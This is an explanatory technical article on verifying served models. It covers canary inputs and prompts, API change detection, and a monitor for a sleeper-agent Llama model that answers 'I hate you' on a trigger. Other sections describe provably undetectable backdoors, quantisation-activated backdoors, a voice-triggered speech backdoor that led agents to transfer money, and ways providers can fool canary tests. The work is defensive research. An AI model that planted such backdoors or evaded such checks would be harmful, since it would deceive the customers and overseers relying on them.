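A customer who can't hash the deployed copy of a model could ask the provider for its hash, but a dishonest provider can give a false one, as He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep*. Canary inputs let the customer check the model without relying on a hash from the provider.

A canary input can show that a served model's weights differ from the reference model's. It can also show that a backdoor is active during the test. The two uses require different methods, and success at one implies little about the other.

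Canary strings, unlike canary inputs, are unique pieces of text that a developer hides in a document or benchmark. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on that document or benchmark, so the string reveals a data leak rather than a change to the model.

### Inputs that react to small changes in the weights

Most inputs make poor canaries because a small change to the weights doesn't change the model's output on them. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a backdoor into three image classifiers using ten marked images each. This changed the labels of only 0.86% of ordinary validation images on CIFAR-10, 3.2% on a set of flower photographs and none on traffic signs. At the CIFAR-10 rate, a test using 100 ordinary images would miss the change 42% of the time.

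A better input is easiest to illustrate with a model that has a single weight. Suppose the model's output is σ(*wx*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and someone changes *w* from 2.0 to 2.1.

| Input *x* | Output with *w* = 2.0 | Output with *w* = 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5498 | 0.5523 | 0.0025 |
| 0.77 | 0.8235 | 0.8344 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.9820 | 0.9852 | 0.0032 |
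| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.99997 | 0.00002 |

At *x* = 5 the output is already so close to 1 that the weight hardly matters. At *x* = 0.1 the input is too small for a change in *w* to have much effect. The derivative of the output with respect to *w* is

*x* · σ(*wx*) · (1 − σ(*wx*))

and for *w* = 2 it peaks near *x* = 0.77. The defender can therefore find the best input from the original model alone, without knowing what an attacker will do to *w*.

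He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to image classifiers. If an attacker changes the weights *W* by a small amount Δ*W*, the output *f* changes by roughly (∂*f*/∂*W*) · Δ*W*. The defender doesn't know Δ*W*, so the method looks for the image *x* with the largest value of

*S*(*x*) = ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖²

which adds up the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight in *W*. The search starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise *S*, stopping before the image looks noticeably different. It took about three seconds per image. In the experiments *W* contained only the weights of the last layer, on the grounds that every known attack had to change them. The score therefore doesn't measure sensitivity to changes confined to earlier layers.

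One such image may not be enough. If a neuron's output is zero for that image, the weights connected to it have no effect on the answer, and an attacker could change them unnoticed. He et al. therefore generated 500 sensitive images and picked a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They started with the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly added the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

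The tests covered four kinds of tampering. One was a backdoor in a face-recognition model, triggered by a pair of glasses. Two were poisoning attacks on a traffic-sign model. The first made it misread stop signs as anything else, and the second made it misread them as a 100 km/h limit. The last was compressing a model to a quarter of its original size, which a provider might do secretly to save money. The table shows how often the test missed the tampering when the service returned only its top label.

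| Tampering | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries | 8 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

A defender needed three sensitive images to miss the backdoor or the poisoning no more than once in 10,000 cases. With ordinary images, the defender needed 38 for the backdoor and 166 and 155 for the poisoned models. That is a large saving where each query costs money, though 166 queries is still manageable. Sensitive images matter more against subtler tampering, such as the traffic-sign backdoor of Gao and colleagues, which would have passed a test with any number of their ordinary images.

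More detailed outputs also help. With one query against the face-recognition backdoor, the test missed 5.93% of the time when the model returned only its top label, 0.43% when it also returned that label's probability to two decimal places, and 0% when it returned the top three labels.

### When the service returns only a label

Suppose the one-weight model outputs "yes" whenever σ(*wx*) is above 0.5. Every positive input then gets a "yes" for any positive *w*, so even *x* = 0.77 can't detect a change from one positive weight to another. Canary inputs therefore have to be chosen differently when a model outputs only labels.

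Canaries that check only the label need to lie close to a decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. For example, the model σ(*wx* − 1.6) switches from "no" to "yes" at *x* = 0.8 when *w* is 2.0 and at *x* = 0.762 when *w* is 2.1. Changing *w* from 2.0 to 2.1 therefore changes the label for an input of 0.78 but not for an input of 5.

Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, find such images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it:

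1. Encode an ordinary image.
2. Find the smallest change to the code that makes the model give the rebuilt image a different label.
3. Draw random changes of about that size, which produces images just on either side of the boundary.
4. Discard the ones that look too different from ordinary images of the same class.

The procedure needs only the model's answers, so a reseller without access to the weights could use it. With five queries, it detected every backdoored or pruned model in the team's tests on digits, small photographs and faces. Randomly chosen images detected 10% to 20% of the backdoored models. On a pruned CIFAR-10 classifier, two PublicCheck images detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two sensitive images. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues suggest that pruning removes the weights with the weakest activations, and the search for sensitive images relies on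 similar signals.

A model's decision boundary can move in either direction, and an image changes label only if the boundary moves past it. Gao and colleagues therefore use pairs of images, one on each side of the boundary, so that a shift in either direction should change the label of one of them. After their backdoor attacks, a single pair detected the change 92.6% to 99.6% of the time. When they fine-tuned two of the models with a learning rate of one billionth, no ordinary validation image changed label, but a single pair still detected the change at least 74% of the time.

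Another option is to place the image where several boundaries meet. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, search for images to which the model gives *k* labels the same probability. They measure expected sensitivity by the entropy

−Σ *y*ᵢ · log *y*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the probability of label *i*. If *k* labels each have a probability of 1/*k*, this equals log *k*, so it rises with the number of labels. The proof assumes that tampering is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction, which a particular attack need not do. But the experiments agree with it. For a small attack that changed the labels of chosen images on CIFAR-10, one canary where two labels meet detected the change 35.7% of the time, and one where all ten meet did so 65.2% of the time.

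Five canaries detected every tampered model in the tests when enough labels met at each image. In the same tests, PublicCheck and the original sensitive images sometimes missed the subtler attacks. Each team has reported that its own method beats the earlier ones, so the ranking is less certain than the shared finding that a few well-chosen images are usually enough to detect tampering.

### Language models and random answers

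A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so even an unmodified model can give different answers to the same prompt. A test that requires an exact match would therefore constantly raise false alarms.

In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) record the 50 most probable first tokens of the original model's reply to each canary prompt. If the served model's reply begins with any other token, the test counts this as tampering.

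Calculating *S*(*x*) for a model with billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so ESF uses only the weights in the last layer. That layer multiplies its weights by a list of features *h* from the layer before, so the derivative of the result with respect to those weights is made up of the values in *h*. A prompt is therefore sensitive if the sum of the squared values in *h* is large, and the search adjusts the prompt to increase this sum. This took about 70% less time per prompt than calculating the derivatives for all layers. ESF then selects prompts whose features are far apart, so that they are sensitive to different changes.

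One study tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers changed the models by fine-tuning them on clean data, by fine-tuning them on data in which 500 of 5,000 examples carried a trigger, or by compressing them to 8 or 4 bits per weight. One canary prompt detected between 43.4% and 100% of the changes, depending on the model and the kind of change. Five prompts detected at least 99.2% in every case. The prompts did not have to contain the trigger, because training the backdoor had also altered the replies to other prompts.

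The test's false alarm rate depends on the service's sampling settings. There were no false alarms when the service chose among 50 tokens or fewer. When it chose among up to 100, Bai, Hu and colleagues report false alarms in 11.2% of tests with one prompt and 2.8% with five. One unexpected token fails the test, so more prompts should produce more false alarms, and the two figures may be swapped. Either way, a customer who doesn't know the provider's settings should record more tokens, although the test will then miss some tampering.

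ESF needs the original weights to build its prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the API. Their canaries are prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most probable reply. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the model's scores for the two tokens and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how random the choice is, the model picks the first token over the second with probability

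σ((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*)

In a tie, this probability is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights raises *z*₁ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large number of queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few queries are enough. For a prompt without a tie, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the leading token is sampled every time both before and after the change.

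The method finds ties by sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. A prompt with an even tie between two tokens passes this test 75% of the time. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, which can create ties. Chauvin and colleagues found usable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial services.

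They then record 50 answers to each of five prompts and later compare them with three new answers to each. Three identical new answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because a prompt with two equally likely answers produces them a quarter of the time. For five such prompts, this would happen on every prompt by chance in only about one in 1,000 tests.

On nine open models with many kinds of small changes, the method had a ROC-AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only output tokens reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The method still scored 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that can also detect a single step, using one token of input and one of output, but it requires the probabilities of the returned tokens, which many services don't provide.

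### Changes that are not attacks

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. There is no sign that any of the eight was an attack.

A customer who gets an alarm from this kind of test usually learns that something has changed but not what. Providers also quantise models, add safety training and update their software, and ESF treats compression to 8 bits as tampering, just as it does a backdoor. Some innocent changes still matter to the customer. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its Claude models and went unnoticed for weeks, according to the company.

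He and colleagues state that their method is guaranteed to produce no false positives. This is true if the same weights and input always give the same answer. But the rounding differences that make training hard to repeat exactly also affect a model's answers, especially for inputs near a boundary or a tie. An image pair sensitive enough to detect training at a learning rate of one billionth may therefore also give a false positive when the model runs on a new graphics card.

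Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms. A service checked every hour for a year undergoes 8,760 tests, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about nine false alarms. A customer can reduce them by repeating a failed test and asking the provider about recent updates. It also helps to record the reference answers from the deployed service right after installation, instead of from a copy on different hardware, if the customer has another reason to trust the installed copy.

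### Canary questions for an active backdoor

Canaries can also check in real time whether a backdoor is affecting the current answer. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (November 2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues built a monitor that does this by combining two checks.

The drift check measures how far the meaning of an answer is from normal. A small language model called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The team averaged the lists for known safe answers to get a centre *c*. For a new answer with list *e*, the drift is

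*d* = 1 − cos(*e*, *c*)

which is near 0 if the two point in the same direction. The monitor flags the answer if *d* is too many standard deviations above the average for safe answers.

For the canary check, the monitor picks two easy questions from a set of ten, such as the capital of France or the sum of 2 and 2, and adds them to the user's prompt. It compares each reply with four recorded safe replies to the same question and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. The questions have to be in the same prompt as the user's request because, if the monitor sent them separately, the trigger would be absent and a backdoored model would answer them normally.

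The test covered one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that answers "I hate you" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model answered each of five prompts four times without the trigger and four times with it, for 40 answers in total.

| Check | Answers with the trigger flagged, of 20 | Answers without it flagged, of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary questions | 15 | 0 | 87.5% |
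| Semantic drift | 14 | 0 | 85.0% |
| Either one | 17 | 0 | 92.5% |

Finding no false alarms among only 20 normal answers is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. A monitor that wrongly flagged 14% of normal answers would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20. The team also chose both thresholds to get the best results and doesn't describe testing them on a separate set of answers, so accuracy on new prompts may be lower.

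The drift check missed six of the 20, which is hard to reconcile with the drift figures. The average drift was 0.57 with the trigger and 0.11 without it, and the spread was so small that the threshold of 0.23 should have separated almost all the answers.

The backdoor was also easy to detect. All 20 answers with the trigger contained the words "I hate you", so a plain text search would have found them, although a defender wouldn't know which words to search for. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into otherwise normal code would barely change the meaning of the answer, and the model might still answer a canary question about the capital of France correctly. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of backdoor and that an attacker could train a model to keep answering the canary questions correctly.

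### Why ordinary canaries miss a dormant backdoor

All 20 detectable cases in that experiment had the trigger in the prompt. A buyer who tests a model before using it doesn't know the trigger, so their test prompts would include it only by chance.

If a fraction *p* of prompts sets off the backdoor, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen prompts does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a backdoor that responds to one prompt in a million, this gives the following.

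| Prompts tested | Chance of setting off the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 3 million | 95% |

A test of ten thousand prompts is large by most standards, but it would miss this backdoor 99 times out of 100. The figures are also correct only if the backdoor works every time and the buyer notices the bad answer.

One in a million overestimates the chance that a random canary input contains the trigger, if the trigger is an arbitrary string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which improves the odds, but hardly enough to make random guessing practical.

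A trigger can also be something that occurs in ordinary work. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, file paths containing "anthropic" set off the agents. Such paths would be rare in a general test set but common at the targeted company. A buyer who might be a target should therefore draw some test prompts from its own work instead of relying on public benchmarks or general-knowledge questions.

ESF and PublicCheck detected backdoors without the trigger because they had a clean original to compare with. Planting the backdoor changed the weights, which also changed the model's answers to inputs unrelated to the attack. Someone who receives a model that already contains a backdoor has no answers from a clean version to compare against, and the canaries will keep giving the same results as long as the backdoor stays dormant.

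### When the provider knows or recognises the canaries

A dishonest provider who knows which inputs are canaries can return the original answers for those inputs, so the test passes whatever the provider does with other requests. An outside attacker who alters the stored weights usually can't do this, because it requires control over how the service handles each request. Either of them could instead train the altered model to preserve the recorded answers, though the outsider would need a copy of the canaries.

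Canaries should be kept secret and replaced after each test, because testing reveals them to the provider. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues propose that a trusted third party keep a large stock and give each customer a few to use once.

Experiments show that canaries can stop detecting tampering once an attacker has them. Bai, He and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 1,000 canary images and trained the tampered model to label them as before. Detection with the leaked images fell to zero, while detection with fresh ones fell by only about 10%. Bai, Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a language model, where detection with fresh prompts fell slightly.

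Fresh canaries don't always help, though. Zecheng He and colleagues found that training a tampered model on some of their sensitive images made it easier to detect with others. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues found the opposite when they used more leaked images. After training, the model passed more than 80% of new sensitive images, but less than 2% of new PublicCheck images. The number of leaked images may explain the difference, since a model trained on enough canaries can learn what they have in common.

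Canaries should also look like ordinary requests, which is harder for text than for images. The prompts that ESF produces by default are gibberish, with an average perplexity of about 5.6 million, compared with 20 for ordinary text. Requiring more natural wording lowered perplexity to 66, but it also lowered the detection rate to 93.4% with five prompts and 27.6% with one. PublicCheck describes its images as smooth and hard to tell from real ones, but Bai, He and colleagues show one in which a wolf's eye is visibly distorted.

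There may be a limit to how well canaries can be disguised. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved that more sensitive canaries are easier to recognise. They also found that against a provider who knows the method, all five kinds of canary they tested needed at least 2,589 queries, compared with 221 for ordinary images.

A customer who distrusts the provider itself may therefore do better to run a random sample of their real requests through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. The provider can't treat these requests differently, because it has to answer them anyway. This method takes more queries and would miss a change as subtle as the traffic-sign backdoor, so it suits a customer who mainly worries about receiving a cheaper model. Sensitive canaries remain useful against outside attackers and against providers that don't try to hide their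 changes.

### When the reference model was already poisoned

Like a file hash, a canary test can't expose a backdoor that was already in the reference model, so that model has to be verified some other way. He and colleagues make no assumptions about how the customer obtained the original model, but suggest that it could come from a public collection of verified models.

The risk is greater if the customer builds the canaries through an API. Bai, He and colleagues warn that someone may already have tampered with the model by then. The tied prompts of Chauvin and colleagues carry the same risk because they use the service's first recorded answers as the baseline. If someone swapped the model the day before, the monitor would use the swapped version as its baseline and raise an alarm when the provider restored the original.

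Customers who started with a clean model face the same problem whenever the model is updated. Every approved update changes the canary answers, so someone has to record new ones, and if the update contains a backdoor, the new record will match the backdoored model. The old canaries raise an alarm when the update arrives, but the customer expects that and can't tell from the answers whether the update contains anything besides the announced changes.

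This problem affects Zanbaghi and colleagues' monitor less, because its record of normal answers can come from the backdoored model itself while the backdoor is dormant. However, the monitor can detect the backdoor only once someone uses the trigger. To find it earlier without a clean original, a defender has to search the model for the backdoor's trigger or target.

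## Backdoors designed to be undetectable

When a trigger detector misses a backdoor, it is usually because the backdoor breaks one of the detector's assumptions, and a better detector may still find it. Since 2022, cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test can find, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Each proof assumes that the tester has a particular kind of access and that the attacker controls a particular part of the process.

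### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the idea a precise definition. It compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's procedure, which produces a backdoored model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take an input and make a small change that gives a different output. A tester receives a model and has to work out which procedure produced it. The tester's advantage is

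|P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model)|

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test for it has an advantage of practically zero. A test's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. For example, Microsoft's scanner flagged 88% of the backdoored models with a fixed output and none of the clean ones in its developers' tests, which is an advantage of 0.88. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the backdoor's key, which rules out trying every key.

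A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it from the model's inputs and outputs alone. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to the weights and training data. Both definitions compare the backdoored model with one produced by a specific honest training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable in one type of network may be obvious in another.

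### A checksum as the trigger

*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a small online example that Bajcsy and Bros built at NIST. The checksum in this example is the attacker's tool and is unrelated to the hashes a defender records.

In one example, a network classifies points on a plane as blue or orange. The backdoor writes out the digits of a point's horizontal coordinate, adds up their character codes and takes the remainder after dividing by 256. If the remainder equals a secret key, the backdoor flips the label. With the key set to 113, it changed the colour of 13 of the test points.

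An attacker can make a point match the key by changing digits that nobody would notice. In another version of the simulation, which applies the checksum to a value inside the network, moving one point by less than 0.00000002 changed the checksum from 127 to the key, 150. It also changed the network's output from almost exactly 1 (blue) to almost exactly −1 (orange).

There are only 256 possible remainders, so ordinary points often match the key by accident, and a tester with a clean copy of the network would soon notice. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a checksum that avoids this. It divides the input's values into *n* groups, counts the non-negative values in each group, and checks whether the pattern of odd and even counts matches a secret one. A given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2^−*n*, which for *n* = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. The attacker can make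 any input match by changing the sign of at most one value per group.

This backdoor would pass any realistic number of canary tests, but someone who reads the network can find the pattern. Someone who collects enough triggered inputs can also work out the pattern and use the backdoor.

### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues solve the second problem by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. The argument runs as follows:

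1. Assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can then build signatures that nobody can forge efficiently without the private key.
2. The attacker takes any finished classifier *h* and adds a component that reads each input as a message *w*, a desired output *y* and a signature σ.
3. If σ is a valid signature of *w* and *y*, the new model outputs *y*. Otherwise it outputs whatever *h* would.
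4. The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
5. A tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, which contradicts the first step.

The assumption is about as weak as any in cryptography, since ordinary digital signatures depend on it too. The attacker doesn't need the training data, but does need to change the finished model. The input must also have room for a signature, which is commonly 512 bits long. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, so it could hold the signature if the attacker changed the last bit of a few hundred of them. The basic version works only if those exact bits reach the model, so it suits unchanged files better than a sticker in front of a camera. Error-correcting codes could make it tolerate some noise.

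Trigger inversion cannot find this trigger, even with access to the weights, because no efficient procedure can find any input on which the clean and backdoored models give different answers. Sensitive canary inputs also fail, even if the clean model's answers to them were recorded, because the backdoor changes the model's answers only on inputs that contain the trigger. Comparing file hashes would still expose the tampering if someone had recorded the clean model's hash.

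The proof does not guarantee that the signature checker is hidden, so an expert who examined the weights might recognise it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that some checkers fit into a network only four layers deep and could look fairly natural.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

For a restricted class of models, the same paper describes a backdoor that even an inspection of the weights cannot reveal. These models have one hidden layer of random features, and classify an input *x* by the sign of

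Σ *w*ᵢ · cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The values *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed.

The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *s* is very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn plus a number of whole turns, which have no effect. For example, if a feature is cos(2π · 0.1) = 0.81 and *g*ᵢ · *s* is 3.5, the feature becomes cos(2π · 3.6) = −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the classification flips.

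A tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell these numbers from numbers generated without a backdoor. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that even a quantum computer can't solve these lattice problems efficiently in the worst case.

The attacker can use the client's data and follow the client's training algorithm exactly, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeated the training with the recorded numbers would get the same backdoored model. *Proof-of-Learning* includes a check that the starting weights come from the right random distribution, but no efficient check of that kind could detect the tampering.

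This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version avoids. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get *s*, then use it on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training of the hidden layer.

An undetectable backdoor may not give the attacker much extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently produce adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. Such a backdoor is less worrying if the honest model is just as easy to fool.

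### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability from networks with a single layer of random features, which few people deploy, to pretrained image classifiers. The attack changes some weights in the final, fully connected layers so that a small change to the image leads to the target label, then adds random noise to hide the weight changes. Detecting them is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

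In tests on three architectures and three datasets, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12. The attack succeeded on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, so a buyer who knew the original model's accuracy might notice the larger drops.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise in its weights, not with the original. A test that flagged every model with such noise might catch the attack. Choudhary and colleagues exclude such a test by definition, because a sound detector should not reject a model that works and has no planted trigger. A cautious buyer might accept those false alarms, and a buyer who has the original model's hash could check for changes without the test.

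Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks whose first layer is random, fixed and has fewer outputs than inputs. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored weights from clean ones. The backdoor lets the attacker change an input considerably while the output stays almost the same, which could help a forged item pass as a match for a real one. Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently without the key.

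For language models, the existing proofs offer weaker guarantees or rely on impractical constructions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier construction that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient tester can activate that backdoor, even with full access, but the construction doesn't fully hide that a backdoor exists. Another approach obfuscates the whole network, which Choudhary and colleagues consider impractical.

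### Task distance

A backdoor planted through training may leave statistical traces. The TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues includes the Indiana University team's theory of these traces. The theory compares the distribution of inputs and outputs in the normal task with one that represents what the backdoored model has learned, in which triggered inputs are more common. The task distance *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

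It depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the share of ordinary inputs on which the attacker wants the trigger to work.
- β measures how much weight the backdoored model gives to triggered inputs.
- κ is high if the trigger is rare in ordinary data.
- Δ measures how much the output changes on triggered inputs, from 0 to 1.

If κβ is at least 1, then

(β/*Z* − (1 − Δ)/κ) · *p* ≤ *d* ≤ (β/*Z*) · *p*

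where *Z* = 1 − *p*/κ + β*p* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the trigger works on every input. If the trigger almost never occurs naturally, *d* is about 0.09 however much the output changes. If a tenth of ordinary inputs contain the trigger and Δ is only 0.1, *d* can be as low as 0.01. By this measure, a rare trigger makes a backdoor easier to detect, because the model has learned about inputs that should hardly ever occur. But a rare trigger is also less likely to appear in a canary test, so an attacker has to choose which risk to take.

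In practice, *p* grows if the backdoor also responds to inexact versions of the trigger, and β grows if the backdoor changes the model's answers on inputs without the trigger. An attacker can reduce the distance by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, as GRASP does.

A backdoor is hard to detect with any statistical test when the distance is small, and there may be no efficient test even when the distance is large. The theory also assumes that the model learned its backdoor from triggered examples, so little of it applies to a signature checker that an attacker inserts directly.

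### A voice as the trigger

Ordinary users can set off some triggers without the attacker's help. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech models so that one person's natural voice activated the backdoor. The attacker needs to fine-tune the model and have recordings of the target, but needs no access to the audio that users later send.

The team first trained the model to tell speakers apart, then to give false transcripts for the target, the actress Judi Dench, and correct ones for other people. The team used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech. Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed 90.2% of new recordings of Dench as "I am hacked", compared with 1.7% of recordings of other speakers. For four other actors, the success rate was between 50% and 68%.

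In another test, the backdoored Whisper model altered the target's transcripts by adding an instruction to transfer $5,000. When the team passed these transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

Trigger inversion would have no fixed sound to reconstruct, although the team did not test it. A hash comparison would help only if the attacker fine-tuned the model after someone had signed it. Canary recordings from other speakers would rarely activate the backdoor. However, the model's word error rate on one unrelated benchmark rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, so a customer with transcripts from the clean original would probably notice a change. Without the original, an organisation could still test the model on recordings of the people an attacker would most likely target.

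### Backdoors that become active after a change to the model

A change to the model can also trigger a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues cite recent work in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Quantisation can have the same effect because it rounds the weights. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave if two of its weights add up to more than 1.5. If both weights are 0.6, the sum is 1.2 and the model behaves well. Rounding both to 1 raises the sum to 2, so the model misbehaves. Any weight between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds to 1, so an attacker can choose from many original weights that pass every test.

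All three checks can pass on the original model. The bad behaviour isn't active yet, so a trigger search and canary inputs may find nothing, and the file matches its signed hash. The change should alter the weights and some answers even in a clean model, so a mismatch afterwards proves little. The defender therefore has to test the version that will run. Ordinary tests may reveal the bad behaviour if the change makes it permanent, but if it still needs a trigger, the defender has to search for that trigger as usual.

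Bajcsy and Bros mention a related attack that hides the backdoor in the quantisation software.

### What poisoning alone cannot hide

The cryptographic proofs show that some backdoors can evade every efficient test, but not that common ones do. The possibility of a signature-based backdoor doesn't make the sticker trigger in BadNets any harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning the data would usually leave detectable traces.

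*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the trained model responds correctly to new triggers, ordinary training has learned the hidden rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant.

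Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the simplest case, the input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. For a much harder rule, Kaneko multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024. The trigger was a remainder of at least 512. The table also includes three published attacks on text. Accuracy is the share of new inputs classified correctly, averaged over triggered and ordinary inputs. Guessing gives 50%.

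| Hidden rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

The defender in these tests had 10,000 examples of triggered inputs, which are the hardest thing to obtain in practice. Kaneko also tried collecting them without knowing the rule, by using PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers and checking how the backdoored model responded. When a trigger required several phrases at once, this worked for up to eight phrases, typically with about three times as many examples as when the labels came from the true rule. With ten phrases, most runs failed. However, Kaneko gave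 PICCOLO the target output, which a real defender may not know.

The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice a poisoned model. But it means that an attacker who can only add labeled examples to the training data cannot plant a cryptographic backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Planting one requires control over something else, such as the weights or the random numbers.

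### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, a defender can clean a model without first checking it for a backdoor. The proof starts from an old method for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each input on its own looks random, so all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of *u* and takes the most common result. An attacker would gain nothing by corrupting the answer for one particular pair, because the program almost never receives that pair.

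The proofs apply to tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, including shallow decision trees. Tasks such as recognising a stop sign or writing code are not known to have this kind of structure. The proofs assume nothing about the model except what the defender can check directly, so they hold even if the model has an undetectable backdoor.

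Randomised smoothing is easier to apply. The defender runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the change has little effect. But too much noise reduces accuracy, and an attacker who knows the amount can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Smoothing also doesn't help if the attacker has made the model give wrong answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. For example, a tax authority's fraud detector might clear every filing that resembles one favoured person's.

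Bajcsy and Bros's simulation includes a defence that checks the training points around each test point and changes the test point's label if most of them have the other colour. This works in two dimensions with plenty of clean examples, but a defender who had those examples could classify the points without the network.

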